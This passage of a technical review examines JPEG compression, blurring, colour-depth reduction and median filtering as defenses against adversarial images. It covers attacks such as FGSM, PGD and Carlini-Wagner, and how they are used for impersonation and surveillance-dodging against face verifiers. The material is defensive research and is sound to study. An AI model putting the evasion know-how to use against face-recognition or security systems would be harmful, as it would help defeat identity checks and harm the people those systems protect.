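# JPEG Compression, Blurring and Feature Squeezing as Defenses Against Adversarial Images, and Their Limits at Low False-Positive Rates

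## Adversarial images, face verification and the two kinds of false positive

A preprocessing defense is a fixed transformation that a system applies to every image before a neural network processes it. The usual choices are JPEG compression, blurring and reducing the number of colours. They are meant to protect the network against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that the network gets them wrong. The hope is that the alteration is fragile enough for a fairly rough transformation to erase it while leaving the picture readable.

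Filtering images before they reach the network is appealing mostly for practical reasons. A filter needs very little computation and no retraining, and because it leaves the network unchanged, the same filter can be used with a digit reader or a face-recognition system. The best-known alternative, adversarial training, means generating adversarial examples and retraining the network on them with their correct labels. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) estimates that this at least doubles the computation needed for training, and it works best when the developer has correctly guessed which attacks will be used. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of attacks on face recognition, found that it also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs. A developer who has already used adversarial training can still add a filter.

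A developer can use such a filter in two ways. The first is to feed the filtered image to the network and accept its answer. The second is to run the network on both the original and the filtered image and raise an alarm if the answers differ too much. Xu and colleagues call this second method feature squeezing, though some later papers use that name for colour reduction alone. False alarms are possible only with the second method, because the first is not a detector.

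### Measuring a perturbation

The perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the adversarial image and the original. Nobody has a formula for what a human eye will notice, so researchers use three rough measures of the perturbation's size instead. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define them on images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel value. L2 is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L0 is the number of pixels that changed, regardless of how much.

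Take a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01, the L-infinity size is 0.01, the L0 size is 10,000 and the L2 size is √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 1. If the attacker instead turns one black pixel white, L-infinity is 1, L0 is 1, and L2 is again 1. So a faint haze over the whole picture and a single glaring dot can have the same L2 size, although a filter that removes haze may do nothing about dots. (Some papers count pixel values from 0 to 255, and there a limit of 8 means about 0.03 on the scale used here.)

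*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why a faint perturbation can do harm, and most later work starts from its explanation. A simple model might multiply each pixel value by a weight and add up the results. An attacker who knows the weights can raise each value by a small amount ε where the weight is positive and lower it by ε where the weight is negative, so that every change moves the sum in the same direction. With n values and an average weight size of m, the sum moves by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If ε is 0.004, about one step on an 8-bit colour scale, and m is 0.01, the sum moves by about 6. Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out and move the sum by about 0.02. The harm therefore comes much more from the perturbation's alignment with the weights than from its size. Goodfellow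 and his co-authors argue that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them.

### What the attacker knows

Most of the networks in this literature are classifiers, which compute a score for each class in a fixed list and output the class with the highest score. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong class, which is harder.

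In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and parameters, and can therefore compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change with each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and usually builds the adversarial image against a substitute network. The image often transfers, meaning that it also fools the target network.

Attacks also differ in whether they take the defense into account. A non-adaptive attack targets the model alone, while an adaptive attack targets the model and its defense together. This distinction is easy to confuse with how much access the attacker has to the model, partly because papers define the terms differently. Xu and colleagues measure how well their filters restore correct labels against an adversary who has full access to the network but does not know that the images are being filtered, so the attack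 is white-box and non-adaptive. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) includes knowledge of the defense in its definition of "white-box", which would exclude that adversary. A claim that a filter withstands white-box attacks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the attacker took the filter into account.

### The attacks that later results name

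The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is the nudging trick applied to a real network. It takes the gradient of the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) and moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label and J the loss. The attack takes a single step. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an ε of 0.25 made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. But FGSM is designed for speed, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that it underestimates how vulnerable a network is in the worst case.

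The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin and colleagues, repeats the FGSM step many times with a smaller step size. After each step, it clips the pixel values to within ε of the original. The gradient changes as the image changes, so many small steps work better than one large one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same, but starts from a random point inside the permitted range. Madry and colleagues, who proposed it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), restarted it from 100,000 random points around each example in one experiment to check for much worse perturbations nearby. The random starts do not always matter much. Yang and colleagues ran only BIM on their face-recognition models, reasoning that PGD performs about the same. Still, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) says that PGD has become the standard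 benchmark attack for evaluating defenses.

FGSM, BIM and PGD limit the size of the change to an image and raise the classifier's loss as much as they can within that limit. The other two named attacks look for the smallest change that fools the classifier. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the boundaries between classes as flat near the image, computes the shortest Euclidean step to the nearest one, and repeats from the new position until the label changes. It is untargeted because it moves the image toward whichever boundary is closest.

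The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty, computed from the raw class scores, for failing to reach the target class. A constant c sets the penalty's weight, and the attack uses a binary search to find a value of c that balances the two terms well. There are versions for L2, L-infinity and L0. An attacker can also look for high-confidence examples, in which the wrong class scores well above the others, and Carlini and Wagner recommend these for testing defenses.

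Xu and colleagues ran most of these attacks, though not PGD, on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used 100 images and adjusted the settings to get confident mistakes where they could.

| Attack | Goal | Seconds per image | Success | Confidence in the prediction | L-infinity size | L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | any wrong class | 0.02 | 85% | 85% | 0.016 | 0.863 |
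| BIM | any wrong class | 0.2 | 92% | 95% | 0.008 | 0.368 |
| DeepFool | any wrong class | 0.4 | 98% | 73% | 0.028 | 0.235 |
| CW (L2 version) | one chosen class | 10.4 | 100% | 98% | 0.034 | 0.288 |

The CW perturbation is a third the size of the FGSM perturbation in L2 norm and takes about 500 times as long to compute. DeepFool's perturbation is smaller still, but DeepFool only has to reach the nearest wrong class, and the classifier is much less confident in the resulting mistake. These comparisons don't show which perturbation would survive a filter.

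### How a face verifier decides

Face verification is the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. A phone does it when it compares the face in front of the camera with the one its owner enrolled. (Face identification, which searches a whole database for a match, is a different task.)

A face detector first finds the face in the photograph and draws a box around it. An alignment step then rotates and scales the face so that the eyes, nose and mouth are in standard positions. Yang and colleagues, for instance, use a detection network called MTCNN for this and resize the result to 112 by 112 pixels. Kilany and Mahfouz report that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a well-known face-recognition network, from 98.87% to 99.63% on the standard test set, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW).

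Next, a network turns the aligned face into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Training arranges these lists so that photographs of one person land close together and photographs of different people land far apart. The system computes the distance between the new embedding and the reference embedding, and accepts the pair as a match if the distance is below a threshold δ. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, where f(x) is the embedding of image x, the rule is to accept when

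$$D(x_1, x_2) = \|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\|_2^2 < \delta$$

Since they scale every embedding to length 1, this distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity and lies between 0 and 4. Their threshold for FaceNet is 1.159, so the system accepts any pair whose cosine similarity is above roughly 0.42.

A classifier always outputs the class with the highest score, however low that score is, so an attacker has to raise one class's score above the others. A face verifier instead compares the distance between two faces with a threshold. It has no fixed list of people to choose from, so it can compare two faces that were both absent from its training data, and it can reject everyone. The operator sets the threshold after training and can move it at any time without changing the network. To fool the verifier, an attacker has to move the distance across that threshold.

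An attacker can attempt either impersonation or dodging. In impersonation, the attacker makes a face match someone else, for example to unlock that person's account, so the distance has to fall below the threshold. In dodging, which Kilany and Mahfouz call obfuscation, the attacker makes a face fail to match its owner, for example to get past surveillance, so the distance has to rise above the threshold. FGSM and BIM are easy to adapt by replacing the classifier's loss with the embedding distance. CW is harder to adapt because a verifier has no class scores from which to build a penalty. For dodging, Yang and colleagues include the threshold δ in the attack's objective through a penalty of max(δ − D, 0), which drops to zero once the distance D reaches δ.

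Yang and colleagues describe impersonation as generally harder than dodging, but their white-box measurements do not really support this. With the CW attack, impersonation required a smaller median perturbation than dodging on 14 of their 15 undefended models. Which is harder probably depends largely on the threshold, since a stricter one makes impersonation harder and dodging easier.

### Setting the threshold

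A face verifier's false-accept rate (FAR) is the share of pairs of photographs of different people that it wrongly accepts. Its false-reject rate (FRR) is the share of same-person pairs that it wrongly rejects.

An operator who wants a particular FAR collects many pairs of photographs of different people, computes the distance for each pair and sorts the results. In an invented example with 10,000 pairs, the eleven smallest distances are 0.58, 0.71, 0.83, 0.90, 0.97, 1.02, 1.08, 1.13, 1.19, 1.23 and 1.26. A FAR of 0.1% allows ten wrong acceptances, so the threshold goes between the tenth and eleventh distances, for example at 1.25. A FAR of 0.01% allows only one, so the threshold has to drop to between 0.58 and 0.71, for example to 0.65.

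Distances between photographs of the same person also vary, because pose, lighting, expression and age differ from one photograph to the next. Suppose that of 1,000 same-person pairs, 20 have a distance above 1.25 and 130 have a distance above 0.65. Then the same network has an FRR of 2% at the looser threshold and 13% at the stricter one. Same-person and different-person distances overlap, so a threshold low enough to reject nearly every stranger also rejects some rightful owners.

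Real thresholds move about as much as the invented ones. *SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019), a study of attacks that edit features such as hair colour or glasses, lists the thresholds for a 101-layer face-recognition network. The threshold is 1.244 at a FAR of 0.1% and 0.597 at a FAR of 0.01%. Accuracy falls from 98.78% at the first threshold to 92.80% at the second. Accuracy counts both kinds of error, but the stricter threshold reduces false accepts, so the loss must come from same-person pairs that the verifier now rejects. If half of the test pairs were same-person pairs, as is usual, the FRR would have risen from about 2.3% to about 14.4%.

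Measuring a very low FAR also takes a lot of data. The standard LFW protocol has 3,000 different-person pairs, so a FAR of 0.01% would correspond to 0.3 of a pair. Yang and colleagues use LFW, but with the threshold that the standard protocol gives as optimal for each model rather than one that meets a strict FAR. Their attack success rates and those in *SemanticAdv* at a FAR of 0.01% were therefore measured on verifiers at quite different settings, even where the attack has the same name.

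### One name for two error rates

The term "false-positive rate" has different meanings in papers on adversarial-image detectors and papers on face verification. A detector produces a false positive when it flags a clean image as adversarial, and a verifier does so when it matches the faces of two different people. This report uses "false-alarm rate" for detectors and "false-accept rate" (FAR) for verifiers.

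Xu and colleagues use "false positive" to mean a clean image that the detector flags. Their detector scores how much the network's output changes after filtering, and they set its threshold so that no more than 5% of clean images exceed it. Qiu and colleagues use "FPR" for the face verifier's false acceptance rate (FAR). Their paper also tests a detector at a setting where it flags 10% of benign inputs, so both rates appear within a few pages of each other.

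| | Detector's false-alarm rate | Verifier's false-accept rate |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | clean images that set off an alarm | pairs of different people that pass as a match |
| What sets the threshold | scores of clean images | distances between different people |
| Values in these papers | 5% (Xu and colleagues) | 0.1% to below 0.01% (Qiu and colleagues) |
| What a lower rate costs | more attacks go unnoticed | more rightful owners fail to match |

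Lowering these rates has opposite effects on an attacker. A detector that raises fewer false alarms must allow larger changes in the network's answer, which makes every attack easier to hide. Impersonation gets harder, however, when a verifier requires smaller distances in order to accept fewer strangers. The statement that a defense "does badly at low false-positive rates" can therefore mean either that a detector misses many attacks once its alarms have to be rare, or that impersonations built to satisfy a strict verifier still work after compression or blurring. The second claim is much less obvious and needs its own evidence.

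A system with a detector in front of a face verifier has two false-positive rates, which measure different errors and so can't simply be added together. Suppose the detector's false-alarm rate is 5% and the system refuses any image that triggers an alarm. Out of 10,000 attempts by rightful owners, the system will refuse about 500 before the verifier compares anything. To the owner, each refusal looks like a false reject. The detector's false positives therefore increase the share of owners the system turns away, but don't change the verifier's own FAR.

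## What JPEG compression, blurring and colour reduction do to a perturbation

Suppose an attacker may change each pixel in a flat grey patch by up to 8 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. If every pixel starts at 100, the attacker could raise them all to 108 or alternate 108 and 92 in a checkerboard pattern. Both perturbations have the same L-infinity and L2 sizes, but a slight blur leaves the uniform shift unchanged and shrinks the checkerboard to almost nothing.

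Perturbations differ in spatial frequency, which is how rapidly the brightness rises and falls across the image. A uniform shift has a frequency of zero, and a one-pixel checkerboard has the highest frequency a pixel grid can hold. Frequency explains most of what blurring and JPEG compression do to a perturbation, but less of what colour reduction and median smoothing do.

### JPEG compression

JPEG makes image files smaller by storing fine detail less precisely than broad shapes. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) lists the steps that matter for a defense as colour conversion, shrinking the colour channels, a discrete cosine transform (DCT) and rounding. The encoder then compresses the rounded numbers without loss, so this last step does not affect a perturbation.

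The colour conversion turns red, green and blue into one brightness channel, called luminance (Y), and two colour channels, called chrominance (Cb and Cr). The usual formula for brightness is

$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$$

Cb and Cr roughly measure how blue and how red a pixel is compared with its brightness, Y. Adding 8 to all three colours raises Y by 8 and does not change Cb or Cr. Adding 8 to red and subtracting 8 from green lowers Y by only about 2 but raises Cr by about 7.

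The encoder usually shrinks the chrominance channels next, by averaging each 2-by-2 square of pixels into a single value. If the attacker's red-green change flips sign from one pixel to the next, it averages to zero, and the chrominance part of the perturbation is gone before the DCT. The averaging also removes real colour detail. Zhang and Gao (2021), in *Countering Adversarial Examples*, examined 10,000 ImageNet photographs and adversarial versions of them. They found much less variation in Cb and Cr than in red, green and blue, and they compressed the red, green and blue channels directly to keep more colour information for the classifier.

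The encoder now cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed wave patterns. The weights are the DCT coefficients. With f(x, y) as the pixel value minus 128, they are

$$F(u,v) = \tfrac{1}{4}\,C(u)\,C(v)\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} f(x,y)\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

where C(0) is 1/√2 and C is 1 otherwise. Larger values of u and v mean faster waves. F(0, 0) belongs to the pattern with no wave at all, so it records the block's average brightness. Because the formula only multiplies and adds, the coefficients of an adversarial block are those of the original plus those of the perturbation. For a uniform shift of 8, F(0, 0) changes by ¼ × ½ × 64 × 8 = 64, and the other 63 coefficients do not change.

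Up to this point (apart from the shrunken colour channels) JPEG has lost nothing. The loss comes when the encoder divides each coefficient by a step size Q(u, v) and rounds to a whole number. The decoder later multiplies by the same step:

$$F'(u,v) = Q(u,v)\cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{F(u,v)}{Q(u,v)}\right)$$

The JPEG standard (CCITT, 1992) includes an example table of quantization steps for luminance, with a step of 16 for F(0, 0) and 99 for F(7, 7), the highest-frequency coefficient. The chrominance table is coarser, with a step of 99 for 51 of its 64 coefficients. Both tables come from experiments on what people can see, and what people can see doesn't predict what a neural network responds to.

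The quality setting in JPEG software scales these tables. According to Debian's *jcparam.c*, a source file from a widely used JPEG library, quality 50 leaves the tables unchanged. Above 50, the library multiplies the steps by (200 − 2 × quality)%, and below 50 by (5000 / quality)%. So quality 75 halves the steps and quality 25 doubles them.

At quality 50, the flat grey patch has F(0, 0) = 8 × (100 − 128) = −224, which is exactly −14 steps. The uniform shift raises the coefficient to −160, or −10 steps. Because the change is exactly four steps, rounding doesn't alter it, and the decoder returns a patch of 108.

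Most of the checkerboard's energy goes into F(7, 7). If the attacker alternates +7 and −7, that coefficient is about 46, less than half the quantization step of 99, so it rounds to zero. The other coefficients also round to zero, and the perturbation disappears. With +8 and −8, the coefficient is about 52.6, just over half a step, so it rounds up to one step and the decoder restores it as 99. The restored pattern peaks at about 24 grey levels near the middle of the block, three times its original amplitude.

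| Quality | Step for F(0, 0) | Step for F(7, 7) | Uniform shift of 8 | Checkerboard of ±8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 8 | 50 | stays at 8 | survives, peaking at about 12 |
| 50 | 16 | 99 | stays at 8 | survives, peaking at about 24 |
| 25 | 32 | 198 | stays at 8 | disappears |
| 10 | 80 | 255 (the maximum) | becomes 10 | disappears |

A pure checkerboard is an extreme case because it puts much of its energy into one coefficient. The DCT preserves total energy, so if every pixel in a block changes by 8 in either direction, the squares of the 64 coefficient changes add up to 64 × 8² = 4,096. The uniform shift puts all of this energy into one coefficient, which changes by 64. If the signs are random, the energy spreads out and a typical coefficient changes by only about 8. In the standard luminance table, 53 of the 64 steps are greater than 16, so a change of 8 is less than half a step for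 most coefficients. This is the usual reason to expect JPEG to work. However, an attacker chooses the signs, and they may favour the coefficients that JPEG stores precisely.

Rounding reliably removes a coefficient change smaller than half a step only if the clean coefficient was close to a multiple of the step. Suppose the step is 16 and the clean coefficient is 7. It rounds to 0, but a change of 2 takes it to 9, which rounds to 16. In ordinary photographs, most fast-wave coefficients are near zero, which is a multiple of every step, so rounding tends to remove small perturbations there. Slow-wave coefficients take all sorts of values, and small changes often make them round to a different multiple.

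Zhang and Gao proposed a general rule for the step size. If no pixel changes by more than ε grey levels, no coefficient can change by more than 8ε, so they set the step to 16ε. That gives 16 for an attack of one grey level and 128 for the 8-level attack, larger than any step in the standard luminance table. Even a step this large doesn't guarantee that rounding removes the perturbation, since the clean coefficient can still lie near a rounding boundary. In practice, Zhang and Gao used a step of 16 where the photograph's own variation was large compared with the perturbation's. Elsewhere they searched for the best step that kept the loss on clean images to at most 1%, and chose 50.

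### Gaussian blur

A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. In a Gaussian blur the weights follow a bell curve:

$$G(x,y) = \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\,e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\sigma^2}$$

Here x and y are distances from the central pixel, and the standard deviation σ sets how far the blur reaches. Software usually cuts the curve off at a small square, called the kernel, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. With a 3 by 3 kernel and σ = 1, they are

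$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.075 & 0.124 & 0.075\\ 0.124 & 0.204 & 0.124\\ 0.075 & 0.124 & 0.075\end{pmatrix}$$

When this kernel is centred on a +8 square of the checkerboard, the centre and the four corners are at +8 and the four sides are at −8. The centre and corner weights add up to 0.5046 and the side weights to 0.4954, so the result is 8 × (0.5046 − 0.4954), or about 0.07 of a grey level. For the uniform shift, all nine pixels are at +8 and the weights add up to 1, so the result is 8.

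Perturbations between these two extremes lose part of their strength. With this blur, a wave of height 8 that repeats every 4 pixels across the image falls to 3.6. A wave of the same height falls to 6.7 if it repeats every 8 pixels, and to 7.7 if it repeats every 16. A wider kernel would weaken these slower waves more, but also eyelashes, fur, lettering and other details of similar width.

Blurring is easier to analyse than JPEG because it doesn't round values to coarse steps. The blurred adversarial image is the blurred original plus the blurred perturbation, whatever the picture shows. A Gaussian blur therefore can't enlarge a perturbation the way JPEG enlarged the checkerboard.

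### Fewer bits per colour channel

Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of a few evenly spaced levels. An ordinary image uses 8 bits per channel, which gives 256 levels. Xu and colleagues scale the values to lie between 0 and 1, multiply by 2^i − 1, round to a whole number and divide by 2^i − 1 again, where i is the number of bits to keep. On the 0-to-255 scale this becomes

$$q_i(p) = \frac{255}{2^i-1}\,\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{(2^i-1)\,p}{255}\right)$$

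At 4 bits per colour channel, each channel has 16 levels, spaced 17 apart. Each pixel of a colour photograph can then have one of 4,096 colours instead of about 16.8 million, but people have trouble telling the result from the original.

A pixel at 100 rounds to 102. If the attacker raises it to 108, it still rounds to 102, so rounding removes the change. But if the pixel starts at 108 and the attacker raises it to 116, it crosses the boundary at 110.5 and rounds to 119 instead of 102. Rounding has then increased the perturbation from 8 to 17.

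If pixel values are evenly spread, a shift of 8 crosses a rounding boundary in 8 cases out of 17, and each crossing produces a jump of 17. The average change is therefore still 8, but the L2 size rises by about 46%. In a photograph with smoothly varying tones, rounding replaces a faint perturbation with a patchier and stronger one. This disruption may be enough to undo an attack that had only just pushed the image into the wrong class, which is probably why rounding works better against small, finely tuned perturbations than against large ones.

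Rounding works much more directly when the clean pixels are already close to the levels that remain. MNIST digits are mostly pure black and pure white, so when an image is reduced to 1 bit, a black background pixel stays black unless the attacker raises it past the halfway point. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the L-infinity version of the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) changed no pixel by much more than a quarter of the range, and 1-bit rounding restored the correct label every time. The L0 version changed a few pixels from nearly one end of the range to the other, and rounding never restored the correct label. Rounding is also very fragile at the halfway point. Xu and colleagues point out that grey values of 0.49 and 0.51 look identical to a person but become black and white.

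### Median and non-local smoothing

A median filter sorts the pixels in a small window and replaces the central pixel with the middle value. Suppose an attacker sets the central pixel of a 3 by 3 window to white, or 255, and its neighbours are 99, 100, 100, 101, 101, 102, 102 and 103. The fifth of the nine sorted values is 101, so the white pixel becomes 101. The result would be the same if the attacker had used 200, because the median depends on how many pixels are brighter than it, not on how much brighter they are. The Gaussian blur described earlier would have left the pixel at about 132 and brightened its neighbours.

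This is why Xu and colleagues chose the median for attacks that change a few pixels by a lot. Unlike an average, the median also tends to keep the edges of objects sharp. The protection ends when most of the pixels in the window, at least five out of nine, have been altered.

The median is far less useful against the checkerboard. On a flat background, a 3 by 3 window centred on a +8 pixel contains five pixels at +8 and four at −8, so the median is +8. A window centred on a −8 pixel gives −8, so the filter returns the checkerboard unchanged, even though it is the highest-frequency pattern possible. Xu and colleagues also use a 2 by 2 window and take the larger of the two middle values when they differ. Each 2 by 2 window on the checkerboard contains two high and two low pixels, so the filter returns 108 everywhere. This turns the checkerboard into the uniform shift, which a mild blur cannot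 remove.

Non-local smoothing averages over similar patches instead of neighbouring pixels. For each small patch, the filter searches a larger area for similar patches and replaces the original patch's centre with their weighted average, giving the closest matches the most weight. Xu and colleagues mainly use a search area of 11 by 11 pixels and patches of 3 by 3. Noise that differs from patch to patch and averages zero cancels out, while edges remain. A uniform shift would not cancel because it doesn't average zero, and a regular checkerboard would not cancel because every patch in it has close matches with the same pattern. Few patches resemble one that contains a single white pixel, so the filter has little to average that pixel with.

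### Which filter suits which perturbation

On the flat patch of grey, the four main filters have almost nothing in common:

| Filter | Uniform shift of 8 | Checkerboard of ±8 | One white pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG at quality 50 | unchanged | stronger, peaking at about 24 | loses fine detail and smears across its block |
| Gaussian blur, 3 by 3, σ = 1 | unchanged | shrinks to about ±0.07 | drops from +155 to +32 and spreads |
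| Rounding to 4 bits | disappears here, but becomes 17 on other greys | becomes −17 or 0 | almost unchanged |
| Median, 3 by 3 | unchanged | unchanged | disappears |

Real attacks follow this pattern fairly well. When Xu and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images with the L0 version of CW, a 2 by 2 median filter restored the correct label in over 85% of cases, while 4-bit rounding and non-local smoothing did so in about 10%. Against the L2 version, which spreads small changes over many pixels, all three worked about equally well. None worked well against the larger perturbations of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

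ImageNet is a partial exception, because 4-bit rounding also restored between 38% and 67% of the L0 images there. Rounding can't undo a large change to a pixel, so it presumably helped by altering the rest of the picture.

With printed stickers and similar patches, the attacker alters a whole region and may use any pixel value there. Naseer and colleagues tested patches of 42 by 42 pixels, far too wide for a median filter with a 3 by 3 window to remove as isolated pixels. The filter still raised accuracy from 11% to about 64%, while rounding to 3 bits barely helped. Naseer and colleagues describe the patch contents as high-frequency noise, so the filter probably worked by scrambling the pattern inside the patch.

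### Are adversarial perturbations mainly high-frequency?

JPEG compression and blurring make sense as defenses only if attacks rely on fine, high-frequency detail. Many researchers assumed for some years that they do, because perturbations look like fine noise and people rarely notice them. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) gave this view some experimental support. It compared the DCT coefficients of 200 CIFAR-10 images before and after several attacks and found that every attack changed the middle and high frequencies most.

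However, that study divided each change by the size of the original coefficient, and photographs have much larger coefficients at low frequencies than at high ones. Changing every coefficient by 8 would alter a low-frequency coefficient of 800 by 1% and a high-frequency coefficient of 4 by 200%. A perturbation with equal energy at all frequencies would therefore look strongly high-frequency on this measure.

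The alternative is to compute the spectrum of the perturbation alone. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) describes a typical procedure. It applies a Fourier transform, which splits the perturbation into waves much as the DCT does. It then averages the power of waves with the same frequency, regardless of direction, and expresses the results as shares of the total. Finally, it groups the frequencies into bands, each twice as wide as the one below. In an image 224 pixels wide, the top band runs from 56 to 112 cycles per image. The limit is 112 because each cycle needs at least two pixels.

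Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured the frequency spectra of perturbations from projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks. Against an ordinarily trained network, the perturbations had roughly equal energy at all frequencies. Photographs have a smaller share of their energy at high frequencies, which explains how the literature can describe perturbations both as high-frequency and as spread across the spectrum. Against an adversarially trained network, the perturbations shifted towards low frequencies, and their spectrum resembled that of natural images.

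The frequencies that matter in a perturbation also depend on the dataset. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) measured which frequencies in a PGD perturbation most influenced a classifier's output. These were the high frequencies for ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks, but the low-to-middle frequencies for networks trained on ImageNet or its smaller version, TinyImageNet, even without adversarial training. The same difference appeared with other architectures and image sizes, and with attacks limited by L2 size. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) tested newer networks and similarly found that an ordinarily trained ImageNet classifier relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart, though it still relied heavily on the middle ones. Many early tests of filters used CIFAR-10,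 which may have made the high-frequency account look more general than it is.

Maiya and colleagues also object to treating recovered accuracy after a blur as evidence that the perturbation was in the high frequencies. The matching experiment would remove the low frequencies instead, but these carry most of what identifies the object, so accuracy would fall whether or not the perturbation had been removed.

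The network's architecture also seems to matter. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports that attacks depend on middle and high frequencies in convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters, and on low and middle frequencies in transformers, which process it as a set of patches. It also found that as a filter lets more high frequencies through, accuracy on adversarial images rises and then falls. The added detail at first helps the network recognise the object, but later brings back the perturbation. A defender would therefore have to tune the blur or JPEG strength, and the best setting for one network may not suit another.

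Some recent evidence does not fit a neat split by architecture or dataset. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) divided images into low and high frequency bands, then divided each band again. The strongest perturbations were in the upper part of the low bands, which a two-way division would hide. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) studied CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and its results were closer to the older view. CLIP's internal representation of adversarial images changed abruptly as a filter removed middle and high frequencies, while its representation of clean and randomly noisy images stayed stable.

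A perturbation's spectrum also depends on the attack method. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) found that perturbations made by adjusting pixels directly keep a broad range of high frequencies, while those made through an image generator's compressed representation are concentrated near zero frequency. *Improving the JPEG-Resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows an example in which the basic iterative method adds high-frequency content that JPEG tends to discard. That example is of the standard pixel-by-pixel attack, and another attack on the same network could produce a very different spectrum.

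The better way to test whether an attack needs high frequencies is to confine it to one band, because an unrestricted attack may consistently use them only because they are easiest to exploit. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) did this with PGD on models that answer questions about images. Attacks confined to low frequencies succeeded 79% of the time, and attacks confined to high frequencies 82%. However, *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* found low-frequency attacks on CLIP inefficient. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't directly contradict each other, but together they rule out any general claim that removing high frequencies is enough to stop attacks.

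JPEG, blurring, rounding and median smoothing can only remove what is small, isolated or fast-changing, and a network can still classify images surprisingly well from what remains. Yin and colleagues filtered ImageNet photographs until only blobs of colour were left, and networks trained on these blobs still picked the correct class out of 1,000 more than 30% of the time. They also added single waves to CIFAR-10 images and found that an ordinary network made many errors at all but the very lowest frequencies. Those waves were several times larger than a typical adversarial perturbation, so the result shows that the network is generally sensitive to such changes, but not how small a change an attacker would need. Still, Yin and colleagues concluded that errors would be easy to find by searching the low frequencies, and that JPEG should therefore not be expected to withstand a worst-case attack.

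## How much accuracy preprocessing restores in image classifiers

A filter may stop an attacker who doesn't know it is there, even if a well-prepared attacker can get around it. The tests that gave these defenses their reputation all use white-box, non-adaptive attacks, which some papers call "grey-box".

Preprocessing can restore almost all of the accuracy lost to an attack, or almost none. On one ImageNet classifier, very light JPEG compression raised accuracy under a Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack from 10% to 74%, close to its 76% on untouched photographs. On another, JPEG raised accuracy under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) from 9% to only 17%. Much of this gap seems to come from how much more the attack changed the image than it needed to fool the classifier.

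### The first JPEG tests

ImageNet photographs are JPEG files, so a network trained on them learns only from JPEG-compressed images. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, reasoned that a perturbation probably pushes an image out of the set of JPEG images, and that compressing it again might bring it back. They attacked OverFeat, an early ImageNet classifier, with FGSM on the whole validation set and then compressed the perturbed images at quality 75. OverFeat classified 58% of the clean images correctly.

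| FGSM change per pixel (0 to 255 scale) | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after JPEG | Share of lost accuracy restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% | 71% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% | 32% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 16% |

In one example from Dziugaite and her co-authors, OverFeat classifies a photograph of an agama lizard as an agama with 99% probability. After a change of one level per pixel, it classifies the image as a rock crab with 93% confidence, and JPEG compression restores the agama label with 96%. Compression was far less effective against the larger changes, even though the researchers describe these as barely visible to an untrained eye. They give no accuracy for compressed clean images, but they found that compression lowered the average probability of the network's top class.

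They also tested whether any disturbance of the same strength would work as well as JPEG. They randomly shuffled JPEG's changes to each adversarial image among the pixels and added them to that image. This noise was exactly as strong as JPEG's changes, but it lowered accuracy from 23% to 7%. JPEG therefore helps against FGSM because of the specific changes it makes, not just because it disturbs the image.

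Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, compared several transformations on Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier. They used 1,000 images and let the attack change each pixel by up to 16 levels. Of the images that the classifier got right before the attack and wrong after it, they measured the share that it got right again after the transformation, which they called the destruction rate.

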